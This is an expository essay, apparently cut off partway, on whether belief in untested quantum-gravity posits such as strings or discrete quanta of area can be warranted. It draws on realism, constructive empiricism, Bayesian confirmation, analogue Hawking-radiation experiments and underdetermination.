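# Speculative and unconfirmed theories: whether belief in unobservable posits such as quantum gravity can be warranted

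## What it means to believe in the unobservable content of a theory

Many scientific theories posit things that nobody can perceive, such as molecules and quarks. Most people who know the evidence believe in both because the theories behind them have passed many demanding tests. But physicists have developed some theories in fundamental physics for decades without being able to test their distinctive predictions, those that rival theories do not share. A theory that has yet to pass any such test is unconfirmed. The leading cases come from quantum gravity, the search for a theory that covers both quantum and gravitational effects. One candidate implies that space consists of discrete quanta, or smallest units, of area and volume. Another implies that electrons and all other particles are vibrating strings. Should anyone believe either claim when neither has passed such a test?

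Physicists disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether to believe theories that have not been confirmed. Dardashti, Dawid and Thébault report in *Why Trust a Theory?*, a collection of essays on the dispute, that many exponents of string theory treat it much like a well-established theory, while critics see that trust as a departure from the principles of empirical science. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "believe", "accept" and "confirm" to mean different things. Those words need fixed meanings before anyone can weigh the arguments, and it also helps to know what the theories are for.

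### What a theory of quantum gravity is for

Most of fundamental physics rests on two theories. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime and works for planets, stars and the expanding universe. Quantum theory works for atoms, particles and the forces between them. Physicists take each theory to hold everywhere, as Crowther (2025) explains in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, but in practice they nearly always need only one at a time. They need both when a huge amount of matter or energy occupies a tiny region, at densities of perhaps 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre, as in the core of a black hole or the first instants of the universe. No tested theory covers both gravitational and quantum effects there. The obvious ways of combining the two theories have problems. For instance, when physicists treat gravity the way they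 successfully treated the other forces, the calculations give infinities that the usual techniques cannot remove.

Crowther points out that the motivation for seeking a theory of quantum gravity is unusual. Quantum mechanics began with observations that older physics could not explain, such as the spectrum of light from hot bodies. General relativity and quantum theory leave very few observations unexplained, so the search for quantum gravity began mainly with theoretical and philosophical worries.

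Three of the candidates will serve as examples. String theory replaces point particles with one-dimensional vibrating objects, and different vibrations correspond to different kinds of particle. According to loop quantum gravity, areas and volumes come in discrete amounts, so something like a network underlies apparently continuous space. According to causal set theory, spacetime consists of separate elementary events, and the only basic relation between them is whether one can influence another.

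The effects of quantum gravity are hard to test because their natural scale is extremely small. Newton's gravitational constant G, the quantum constant ħ and the speed of light c combine to give the Planck length, √(Għ/c³), which is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Butterfield and Isham (1999), in *Spacetime and the Philosophical Challenge of Quantum Gravity*, put the diameter of an atom at about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, a proton at 10⁻¹⁵ and a quark at 10⁻¹⁸ or less. In powers of ten, the Planck length is about as far below a quark as a quark is below a metre.

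The same constants give the Planck energy, √(ħc⁵/G), about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy equivalent of one proton's mass.) A collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, which falls short by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵. The Planck energy is only about the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol, but it is hard to concentrate that much energy in a single collision between two particles.

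This gap would matter less if the rival theories disagreed at low energies. Butterfield and Isham note that, some technical conditions aside, any theory in which gravitons (the hypothetical quanta of the gravitational field) obey special relativity gives the same predictions for low-energy scattering. Physicists also generally expect quantum-gravitational effects to shrink with the ratio of an experiment's energy to the Planck energy, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ at the collider. Butterfield and Isham point out that this expectation assumes measurable quantities depend on simple powers of the ratio. A quantity that depended on its logarithm need not be small, since the natural logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵ is about −35. Nobody can rule out such effects without a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists have also proposed laboratory experiments on gravity at low energies, so the scale argument shows that tests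 are difficult but doesn't settle whether they are impossible.

### The observable and the unobservable

An unobservable posit is something that exists according to a theory but that people cannot perceive with their unaided senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as unobservable ones. A thing can be observable even if no one has observed it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen counts something as observable if people would observe it when it was present to them in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons qualify because a traveller who got close enough would see them with the naked eye.

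The distinction between observable and unobservable is vague. In 1962 the philosopher Grover Maxwell described a series that runs from looking through a windowpane to looking through glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. John Norton's *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), a critical study of van Fraassen, quotes the series and Maxwell's conclusion that any line drawn across it would be arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen answers that a vague word can still be useful if it has clear cases on each side.

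Ian Hacking raised a harder case, a machine that makes grids of the same shape at smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Under a microscope, the invisible grids appear to have the same shape as the visible ones, and microscopes that work on quite different physical principles show the same shape. Hacking thought it unreasonable to doubt that the tiny grids are there. Van Fraassen replied that this reasoning assumes the point at issue, that persistent agreement between instruments must have a true explanation. Few working scientists would go that far, but his position is consistent.

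Strings and quanta of area are clearly unobservable, wherever the line between observable and unobservable falls. Hacking's example is persuasive because several independent instruments detect the same thing, but no instrument has detected a string or a quantum of area. Physicists often use a looser standard and call a thing observable if an instrument can detect it, which is true of electrons but so far not of strings. Belief in strings therefore goes much further beyond the evidence than belief in electrons, even though philosophers call both belief in unobservables.

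### Realism and constructive empiricism

Scientific realism is the view that we should believe what our best-tested theories imply about unobservables as well as observables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three commitments. The metaphysical commitment is that the world scientists investigate exists independently of anyone's mind. The semantic commitment is that scientific claims should be read literally, so a sentence about electrons is true or false just as a sentence about tables is. The epistemic commitment, which is the most disputed, is that our best theories are at least approximately true and give us knowledge of things we cannot perceive. Realists usually defend this commitment with the no-miracles argument, according to which a theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true.

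Realists normally reserve belief for the best theories, meaning mature ones that were not contrived merely to fit known facts, and many also look for successful new predictions. No candidate for quantum gravity has that record. Butterfield and Isham conclude that realists' optimism about successful theories does not apply to quantum gravity, whatever one thinks about truth and a mind-independent world. A realist about electrons can therefore consistently decline to believe in strings.

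Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism keeps the literal reading of theories but requires less belief in them. He writes that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, past and future, including things that nobody happens to observe. Acceptance also involves a practical commitment to keep working within the theory's framework. Constructive empiricism is a doctrine about what science aims at, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it allows a person to believe that an accepted theory is true, although on van Fraassen's view science does not require that belief.

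*To Save the Phenomena* (Van Fraassen, 1976) uses Newton's physics as one illustration of how a theory could be empirically adequate but false. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which every body is either at rest or moving. In one version of his theory, the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. In other versions, the whole universe drifts through absolute space at some constant velocity v. The drift adds the same amount, vt, to the position of every body at time t. It changes neither the distances between bodies nor their accelerations, which are all that Newton's laws of motion govern, so nobody could observe a difference between the versions. If Newton's laws were right about every observable motion, every version would therefore be empirically adequate, whatever the value of v. But the versions contradict one another about how fast bodies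 are really moving, so at most one could be true, and the rest would be adequate but false.

Theories of quantum gravity could be related in the same way. Empirical adequacy concerns actual phenomena, so the readings of a Planck-energy collider that nobody ever builds have no bearing on it. Suppose several candidates reproduced general relativity and quantum theory wherever those work, and never disagreed about anything people could perceive. All of them would be empirically adequate, but if they gave conflicting accounts of what space consists of, at most one could be true.

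Norton complains that constructive empiricism gives no guide to which theories merit acceptance, and traces this to a deep scepticism about learning from experience. The complaint has some force for anyone judging an untested theory, because even believing that a theory is empirically adequate goes far beyond the data. Realists and constructive empiricists mostly argue over how much to believe of a theory that has succeeded. But for string theory, it is an open question whether anyone has good reason to believe even that it is empirically adequate.

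### Belief, disbelief, suspended judgement and credence

Full belief in a claim means taking it to be true, and disbelief means taking it to be false. Someone who disbelieves string theory holds that particles are not strings, which is also a claim about the unobservable world and needs its own reasons. Someone who withholds belief makes no such claim, just as a sensible person who hasn't yet looked at a tossed coin believes neither that it landed heads nor that it didn't.

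Withholding belief in this sense means suspending judgement, which involves more than having no belief. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it, because they could not grasp the question. A person who starts to consider a question, is interrupted and forgets about it has not suspended judgement either. Friedman argues that suspension is an attitude in its own right, a settled state of being undecided, and that a person can suspend judgement while leaning towards one answer.

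A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1 and constrained by logic. A true theory must be empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable, so nobody should have a higher credence in a theory's truth than in its empirical adequacy. Loop quantum gravity implies that areas come in discrete amounts, so that general claim must be at least as probable as the theory. Because the theory also implies a great deal more, a person might reasonably give the general claim a fair chance and the theory a small one. Philosophers disagree about how high a credence must be to count as full belief. Many would say that someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery should be nearly certain of losing but still not believe outright that the ticket will lose.

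These attitudes are hard to tell apart in surveys of physicists. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) asked 1,675 respondents which candidate was most likely to provide a theory of quantum gravity. The most common answer was "no opinion", while 18.9% chose string theory, 17.7% chose the view that gravity is not quantum, and 12.7% chose loop quantum gravity. String theory also led without a majority in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), which collected 85 completed forms at a 2024 conference. Afshordi and colleagues warn that theirs was an open online survey, not a random sample. The wording of the question also limits what can be inferred from the answers. A physicist with a credence of 0.2 in string theory could pick it as the most likely option while suspending judgement about whether it is true. "No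 opinion" could come from someone who has studied the candidates for years and remains undecided, or from someone who has never thought about them. A physicist's choice of research topic is no better as a sign of belief, since it can be reasonable to work on a theory without believing it.

### Two senses of confirmation

Credences should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule states by how much. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

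P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence, and P(H|E) is the credence afterwards. P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is its probability overall. If the evidence is more probable given H than overall, the credence in H rises, and the evidence confirms H in the Bayesian sense, however small the rise. Conclusive confirmation is a much stronger standard, which evidence meets only when it establishes H beyond reasonable doubt.

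Evidence can confirm a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense, by raising its probability, and still leave it unlikely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a medical test that detects a disease in everyone who has it, but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. Suppose that one person in a thousand has the disease. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.101, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a person who tests positive is ill is 0.001/0.101, just under 1%. The positive result raises the probability of illness about tenfold, but the person is still about 99% likely to be healthy.

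An unconfirmed theory can therefore receive confirmation in the Bayesian sense. Although none of its distinctive predictions has passed a test, other considerations may have raised its probability by a little or a lot. One can argue that string theory has gained support in this way without claiming that it is established, and the lack of tests does not refute that argument.

Doctors can find the prior probability of a disease by counting cases, but nobody can count how many theories of a given kind are true. Physicists who agree about the evidence may therefore start from different priors and end with very different credences. Whatever the priors, when two rival theories make some evidence equally probable, Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. If string theory and loop quantum gravity both reproduce general relativity at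 low energies, then no past success of general relativity changes the odds between them.

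## How indirect evidence reaches a theory that has not been tested

A theory can be unconfirmed for different reasons. Physicists may have no way to test its distinctive predictions, or they may have tested some of them and found nothing. They may have designed the theory to fit facts they already knew. Or they may have measured effects of the thing it posits without detecting the thing itself. These situations call for different degrees of belief, so the first step in judging an unconfirmed theory is to find out what evidence it already has.

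### Why theories lack a successful test

Most theories of quantum gravity have no feasible experimental test, because colliders fall far short of the Planck energy. The Large Hadron Collider should not detect strings even if they exist at the Planck scale, so their absence from its data is not evidence for or against them.

A null result counts against a theory to the extent that the theory made a discovery likely. Before the collider began running, many physicists expected it to find new particles, such as the heavy partners that the theory of supersymmetry assigns to every known particle. The 4gravitons blog post *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?* recounts that those particles did not turn up. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a theory and thinks that, if it is true, the collider had an 80% chance of finding its particles. After a null result, the credence should fall to 0.1/(0.1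 + 0.5), or about 0.17. But if the theory allows particles so heavy that the chance was only 20%, the credence should fall only to about 0.44. Two physicists who disagree about that chance can therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same failed search.

Sometimes a theory's main support is old data. Cosmic inflation, the hypothesis that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instants, began as an explanation of why the universe looks so uniform in every direction. Its inventors already knew about the uniformity, so there was no risk that the hypothesis would get it wrong. Inflation also implies a specific pattern of small variations in the density of the early universe, which cosmologists have since measured. But Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich point out in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) that two rival accounts arguably predict the pattern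 equally well. The measurement therefore supports inflation over theories that predict a different pattern, but gives little reason to prefer it to those two rivals.

### Effects detected before their causes

Indirect evidence can be very strong, as it was for gravitational waves. Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses would send ripples through spacetime. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a spinning star that gives off regular radio pulses, in a close orbit with another dense star. According to general relativity, the two stars should lose energy to gravitational waves and slowly spiral together. Timing the pulses over the following years showed that the orbital period of 7.75 hours was shrinking by about 76 millionths of a second per year, which agreed with the prediction to within a fraction of a percent. Few physicists still doubted that gravitational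 waves existed, although nobody had detected one. In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a wave from a pair of merging black holes. It changed the length of the detectors' four-kilometre arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

The neutrino began with much weaker support. In some radioactive decays, a nucleus releases a fixed amount of energy, but the emitted electron carries a varying share of it. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen neutral particle takes the rest. Niels Bohr considered a different explanation, that energy is conserved only on average. At first, Pauli's proposal explained little beyond the puzzle that had prompted it. Then Enrico Fermi built the neutrino into a quantitative theory that predicted the spread of electron energies, and measurements came to support it. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines reported detecting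 neutrinos. Their detector, beside a nuclear reactor, picked up pairs of flashes a few microseconds apart, the signature of a neutrino (strictly an antineutrino) striking a proton. A reasonable person could have become much more confident that neutrinos exist well before that detection.

Evidence can also accumulate for processes we cannot see. In *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, Evans and Thébault (2019) describe how physicists worked out what powers the stars. Light from the core of a star travels only about a centimetre before interacting with other matter, so all the starlight we see comes from the surface layers. But any proposed nuclear reaction has to produce the mix of isotopes (variants of the chemical elements) that astronomers observe, and it has to run at a rate that fits the lifetimes of stars. Early proposals failed to meet one requirement or the other. The reactions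 physicists now accept, which turn hydrogen into helium, met both, and Evans and Thébault regard the model as well supported on those grounds alone.

Neutrinos provided a further test, because they escape from the core of the Sun almost unhindered. The first experiments, in 1968, found fewer than expected. The predicted and measured numbers agreed only after physicists learned that neutrinos change on the way to Earth into types the early detectors could not register.

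In all of these cases, the evidence was good because the unobserved thing had a specific, measurable effect that the known alternatives had trouble producing. Quantum gravity has no equivalent of the shrinking orbit or the missing energy. Its candidate theories instead get most of their empirical support by agreeing with theories that have already passed their tests.

### Support inherited from tested theories

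Any theory of quantum gravity has to agree with general relativity wherever observations have confirmed general relativity. Physicists say that such a theory has general relativity as a limit, meaning that its equations turn into Einstein's at low energies and large distances. A theory with this limit implies everything that astronomers have confirmed about planetary orbits, the bending of light and the pulsar's shrinking orbit. The evidence for general relativity therefore seems to support that theory too.

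A simple calculation shows what it gains. Let G be the claim that general relativity is right throughout the domain of some test, and let X be the new theory's untested posits, such as strings. The new theory is then G and X together. Suppose that P(G) is 0.5 and that P(X|G), the probability of the posits if G holds, is 0.1, so the theory as a whole starts at 0.05. Now a test gives a result E that was certain if G holds and had a probability of 0.1 if it does not. The overall probability of the result was

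P(E) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

By Bayes' rule the probability of G rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The probability of G and X rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The evidence nearly doubles the probability of the new theory, so it confirms the theory in the Bayesian sense.

But P(X|G) is 0.09/0.91, which is still 0.1. Someone who was sure of general relativity and wondered whether to add strings to it would have learned nothing from E. Further tests of the same kind could make G practically certain, but they could not raise the probability of the whole theory above 0.1.

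The calculation also works for posits that have nothing to do with gravity. Suppose X is the claim that Julius Caesar ate eggs on his tenth birthday, with a probability of 0.1. The probability that general relativity is right and Caesar ate the eggs then rises from 0.05 to 0.09 as well. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Most Bayesians accept that the combined claim becomes more probable, but say that the evidence supports only the part about gravity. A theory as a whole can therefore become more probable without its unobservable posits becoming more probable.

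Physicists already had a credence far above 0.5 in general relativity within its tested domain before most of today's candidates existed, so in practice the candidates have little support left to inherit. Crowther and colleagues find the same weakness in the evidence for quantum field theory in curved spacetime, which describes quantum fields against a fixed curved background. In one limit, this framework implies that light follows the curved paths of general relativity, and astronomers have observed that it does. But many other theories could share that limit, so the observation is weak evidence for this framework in particular.

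### Whether string theory predicts gravity

String theorists often say that their theory predicts gravity. They have a good reply to the comparison with Caesar's eggs, because gravity follows from the theory's claims about strings but not from any claim about what Caesar ate. String theory began in the late 1960s as a theory of the strong nuclear force, not as general relativity with strings added. Its equations kept producing an unwanted particle with no mass and two units of spin. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz, and independently Tamiaki Yoneya, connected this particle with the graviton. A quantum theory of strings has to include the particle, and at low energies its behaviour follows Einstein's equations.

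Evidence for G raises the probability of X if X implies G, in the example from 0.05 to 0.09, but leaves it unchanged if X has no connection with G. However, P(X|G) remains 0.1 in both cases. Any rival that also implies G gains by the same factor, so the derivation favours string theory only over theories that cannot reproduce general relativity. String theory's defenders can fairly say that this is a hard test that some rivals have yet to pass. For example, no one has yet fully shown that loop quantum gravity's network of discrete areas and volumes gives rise to the smooth spacetime of general relativity.

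The claim that string theory "predicts" gravity faces two further difficulties. First, physicists already knew about gravity. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that already has probability 1 cannot change the probability of a theory, which is known as the problem of old evidence. A common response is that the 1974 discovery that strings logically imply gravity was itself new and can raise credence in string theory. Second, the best-developed versions of string theory give gravity in ten dimensions, along with extra fields. Physicists have to add an account of why we see only four dimensions, and there are a huge number of ways to do so.

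Curiel (2001) argues in *Against the Excesses of Quantum Gravity* that reproducing established results cannot confirm a physical theory at all, because it is the minimum any such theory must achieve. That goes too far, since a requirement that eliminates some candidate theories must improve the standing of the rest.

In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to derive a formula relating entropy to surface area for a special kind of black hole. Physicists saw this as a triumph, and Dardashti and colleagues report in *Why Trust a Theory?* that recovering the formula has become a benchmark for theories of quantum gravity. Curiel's stronger point is that the formula "has no empirical standing", because nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole. Theorists' agreement about the formula doesn't establish it, since most theorists also agreed for a century, wrongly, that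 light consists of particles of the mechanical kind Newton had in mind. A theory that reproduces general relativity gains support from observations, but reproducing the entropy formula adds only as much support as the formula itself has, which depends largely on whether black holes give off heat.

### Black holes made of sound

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking used quantum field theory in curved spacetime to calculate that a black hole should emit radiation with a temperature proportional to the strength of gravity at its horizon, the surface from which light cannot escape. Larger black holes are colder. One with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, far below the 2.7 kelvin of the radiation that fills the universe, so astronomers have almost no hope of detecting its radiation.

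Hawking's calculation also has a gap, known as the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches light as it climbs away from the horizon, and the stretching grows without limit for light that starts closer to the horizon. Radiation that arrives far away with an ordinary wavelength must therefore have started with a wavelength far below the Planck length, where physicists expect the theory behind the calculation to fail.

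William Unruh proposed a substitute in 1981. He had earlier compared light near a black hole to the screams of a fish going over a waterfall. If the water falls faster than sound travels through it, the screams never get back upstream. Crowther and colleagues set out the mathematics behind the comparison. Sound waves in a moving fluid obey the same equation as waves in a curved spacetime, and a key term in that equation is c² − v², where c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. For a black hole of mass M, the matching term at a distance r from the centre is c² − 2GM/r, where c is now the speed of light. Each expression reaches zero at a horizon. By repeating Hawking's steps for sound, Unruh found that a fluid's horizon should emit a faint thermal hiss of phonons, the quanta of sound. Its temperature T depends on how sharply the speeds change there:

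k_B T = (ħ/2π) × (dv/dx − dc/dx)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and x is the distance along the flow.

The fluid has a version of the trans-Planckian problem. When physicists trace the phonons back to the horizon, the wavelengths shrink below the distance between atoms, where the equations for a smooth fluid no longer apply. With a fluid, though, an experimenter can check whether the radiation appears anyway.

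Jeff Steinhauer of the Technion has done the best-known experiments, using a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. In *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015), he reported radiation that arose spontaneously from quantum fluctuations, with a roughly thermal spectrum. Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) reported a more precise measurement in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*. They held about 8,000 rubidium atoms in a laser beam and used a second laser to create a step, like the lip of a waterfall, that swept along the gas. Relative to the step, the atoms approached at 0.23 millimetres per second, slower than the local speed of sound of 0.52. Beyond it they moved at 0.90, faster than the local speed of sound of 0.31.

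Hawking's theory implies that the radiation comes in pairs, with one partner on each side of the horizon. Muñoz de Nova and colleagues repeated the experiment 7,400 times and looked for matching fluctuations in density on the two sides, since few other processes would produce them. They calculated a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a kelvin from the measured flow. The correlations had the spectrum expected at that temperature without the team adjusting any parameters.

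Physicists have not fully settled what the condensate experiments show. Isoard (2019), in *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate*, calculated that radiation from a model condensate should differ noticeably from a thermal spectrum. *Spontaneous Hawking Radiation from Dynamical Black-Hole Formation in Quantum Spin Systems* (2026), which proposes a new kind of analogue, describes the interpretation of the results as still under discussion.

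Other groups have made horizons from water waves, light and electronic circuits. In *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue*, Procopio, Aguero-Santacruz and colleagues (2026) sent laser pulses lasting 8 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) through 7 millimetres of glass fibre. A strong pulse slightly slows other light in the glass, so its front can act as a horizon for a weaker pulse. The team found the expected partner light in the ultraviolet, near 233 nanometres, at all six infrared wavelengths they tried for the weaker pulse. The spectrum was also lopsided, which they interpret as the radiation altering the strong pulse that produced it. A real black hole should likewise lose energy as it radiates. The team cannot rule out other optical processes with a similar effect.

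In their experiment the weaker pulse triggered the radiation, whereas a black hole's radiation should arise without a trigger. The review *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (2026) reports that nearly all optical experiments so far share this limitation. *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026) lists some experiments that come closer to the quantum effect, including one with single photons in a fibre and one with an artificial horizon in a chain of ten superconducting qubits, the basic units of some quantum computers.

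### Whether laboratory horizons are evidence about black holes

If all of these experiments work as their designers believe, they show that fluids and fibres emit Hawking radiation. Extending that result to black holes requires a further argument. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2014) argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that detecting the effect in several different media could confirm that black holes radiate too.

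Besides matching equations, the argument needs a reason to think that the differences between the two systems don't matter, since unrelated systems can happen to obey the same equations. Dardashti and his co-authors find that reason in calculations that Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published in 2005. These show that, under certain conditions, physics at very short wavelengths barely affects Hawking radiation, whether that physics involves atoms or the unknown structure of spacetime. Physicists call behaviour universal when it doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

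Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) put the argument in Bayesian form in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*. Let U be the claim that very short-wavelength physics does not significantly affect Hawking radiation, and let M be the claim that Hawking's model is right about black holes. If U makes both M and success in the laboratory more probable, then a laboratory success raises the probability of U, and thereby that of M. They prove this for any prior probability of U strictly between 0 and 1.

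To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, let P(U) be 0.6, and let M have a probability of 0.7 if U is true and 0.2 if it is false. The initial probability of M is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. If a laboratory success is twice as probable if U is true as if it is false, it raises the probability of U to 0.75 and that of M to 0.575. More successes in different media would raise the probability of M further, but never above 0.7, its value if U were certain. Dardashti and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and conclude that, with plausible priors, even a very large range of experiments would not establish Hawking radiation in black holes conclusively. Thébault's *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) is less cautious, arguing that a condensate can "stand in" for an astrophysical black hole and provide the same type of evidence as a conventional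 experiment.

Crowther and colleagues reply that the approach begs the question. The original argument assumes that Hawking's model describes black holes adequately. But the model implies the radiation, and nobody knows whether it applies to real black holes. In their view, the experiments can only support the claim that anything the model describes accurately will radiate. They add that Unruh and Schützhold's calculations assume a preferred frame of reference at the Planck scale, which would violate a symmetry of special relativity, and that other experiments make such a violation unlikely.

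They think the Bayesian version has a milder form of the same flaw, because it assumes from the start that U connects the laboratory to black holes. If that were legitimate, they say, physicists could grow ever more certain about black holes without observing one. They compare this to someone who claims that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, including the population of China as a single system, and who tries to confirm the claim by observing thousands of conscious humans. A sceptic would rightly answer that these observations have no bearing on whether the population of China is conscious.

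Evans and Thébault defend the Bayesian argument on the ground that it requires only that M might be true. All learning from evidence requires that much, since a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. They also point out that physicists learned about the cores of stars partly from nuclear reactions in accelerators on Earth, by assuming that nuclei behave alike in both places. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, give the older example of Galileo, who inferred that the Moon has mountains because its shadows resembled those on Earth. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had checked, but his observations were still evidence for mountains.

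These replies answer the charge of circularity against the Bayesian argument, though not against a version that takes Hawking's model as an established premise. They do not settle whether U is a single claim. It could be two claims, that atoms don't disturb the radiation in a fluid and that the structure of spacetime doesn't disturb it near a black hole. If the two are independent, evidence for one has no bearing on the other, just as evidence for general relativity has no bearing on what Caesar ate for breakfast. Physicists had good reason to treat nuclei in stars and accelerators as the same kind of thing, but they have much less reason to think that the smallest structure of spacetime resembles a gas of atoms.

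Nappo and Cangiotti defend a middle position that seems about right. They think the experiments give limited support to Hawking's prediction, because horizons in fluids and in spacetime trap waves in similar ways and physicists know of no critical difference between them. They argue that the experiments support the prediction by showing that the radiation can survive a breakdown of the equations at short wavelengths, so repeating the result in another medium adds little.

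Another reason the support is likely to be small is that physicists already expected the result from the known physics of cold atoms. Muñoz de Nova and colleagues cite calculations, made before their measurement, that put the condensate's temperature within 10% of the value given by Hawking's formula. The measurement therefore cannot change physicists' view of U by much, and it can change their view of black holes only through U.

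Even strong evidence for Hawking radiation would do little to decide between theories of quantum gravity. If the radiation is universal, it would be nearly the same whether spacetime is ultimately made of strings, quanta of area or something nobody has thought of. That universality is also why experiments on a cloud of rubidium might be informative about black holes.

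## Reasons to withhold belief until a theory has been tested

The indirect evidence for string theory and its rivals is thin, but some physicists are confident in them anyway. There are four main arguments against believing such a theory before it has passed a test of its own, each with a different weak point. They concern the reasons people have for believing tested theories, the existence of rivals, the chance of rivals nobody has thought of, and the way physicists arrive at theories of quantum gravity.

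### Success as a reason for belief

Realists usually justify their belief in electrons with the no-miracles argument. The name comes from Hilary Putnam's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that every view except realism makes the success of science a miracle. Our best theories make extraordinarily accurate predictions. This accuracy would be an astonishing coincidence if the theories were badly wrong about unobservable things, but we would expect it if they were roughly right. Realists conclude that the theories are probably roughly right.

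A clever enough person can design a theory to fit facts that are already known, so this kind of success would not be astonishing in a false theory. Realists are more impressed when a theory correctly predicts something that nobody used in building it. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition held by the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who favoured the particle theory, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which he thought absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

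The no-miracles argument infers that a theory is true from its run of correct predictions. String theory has no such run, so the argument gives no reason to think it true. Realists accept this. In *Spacetime functionalism from a realist perspective*, Lam and Wüthrich (2020) write as scientific realists but say that a realist attitude to quantum gravity "would clearly be premature", because the theories are speculative and unconfirmed. They ask only what the world would be like if such a theory were true. Butterfield and Isham reached much the same view two decades earlier.

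Van Fraassen rejects the no-miracles argument, but his alternative explanation of scientific success gives no more support to an untested theory. He compares theories to organisms. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the remaining theories is no more surprising than the fact that surviving species are well adapted. String theory has not been through that selection, so a constructive empiricist has no record of survival from which to infer that it is empirically adequate, and would not need to believe in strings even if it were. Realists and constructive empiricists can both withhold belief in strings, even though they disagree about electrons.

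Realists have become selective about which parts of a successful theory deserve credit, and none of their main proposals extends the success of general relativity to strings. A string theorist might argue that string theory shares in that success because it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. But some realists believe only in the parts of a theory that were essential to deriving its successful predictions, and astronomers can derive the bending of starlight from Einstein's equations without mentioning strings. Others believe in the things that scientists can manipulate, such as electrons steered in a beam, and nobody can steer a string. Structural realists believe in the relations that a successful theory describes, but not in its account of what the related things are. Their view would support the equations string theory has in common with general relativity, but not string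 theory's account of what underlies them.

This argument's weakness is that it removes one reason for belief without showing that there are no others. Peter Achinstein has argued that a convincing case for any unobservable thing has to come from evidence about that thing, as Jean Perrin's case for molecules did in 1908, and not from a general argument about successful theories. Critics also accuse the no-miracles argument of ignoring base rates. A patient who tests positive for a rare disease is probably still healthy, and a successful theory is likewise probably false if true theories are rare enough. Realists therefore need some idea of how common true theories are before they can conclude anything from a theory's success.

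If an untested theory differs from a tested one in how much evidence it has, other kinds of evidence might make up part of the difference. Dawid argues in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that decades of failed searches for alternatives, together with unexpected results, can make a theory's viability probable without a test. By viability he means agreement with all the data that could be collected in a stated regime, such as up to a given energy. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about the theory's agreement with data, and believing in strings requires a further step.

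### Rivals that fit the same data

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of evidence that leaves several possibilities open. Suppose you know that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can rule out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Without more information, you should not believe that the shopper bought exactly two oranges.

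String theory, loop quantum gravity and causal set theory are all candidate theories of quantum gravity, and all are meant to agree with general relativity and quantum theory wherever physicists have tested those theories. They appear to conflict about what exists at the smallest scales, and no observation favours one over the others. If they do exclude one another, a person's credences in them cannot add up to more than 1, so at most one can be above 0.5. Someone who gives 0.3 to the possibility that every current candidate is wrong, and divides the rest evenly between five candidates, has a credence of 0.14 in each.

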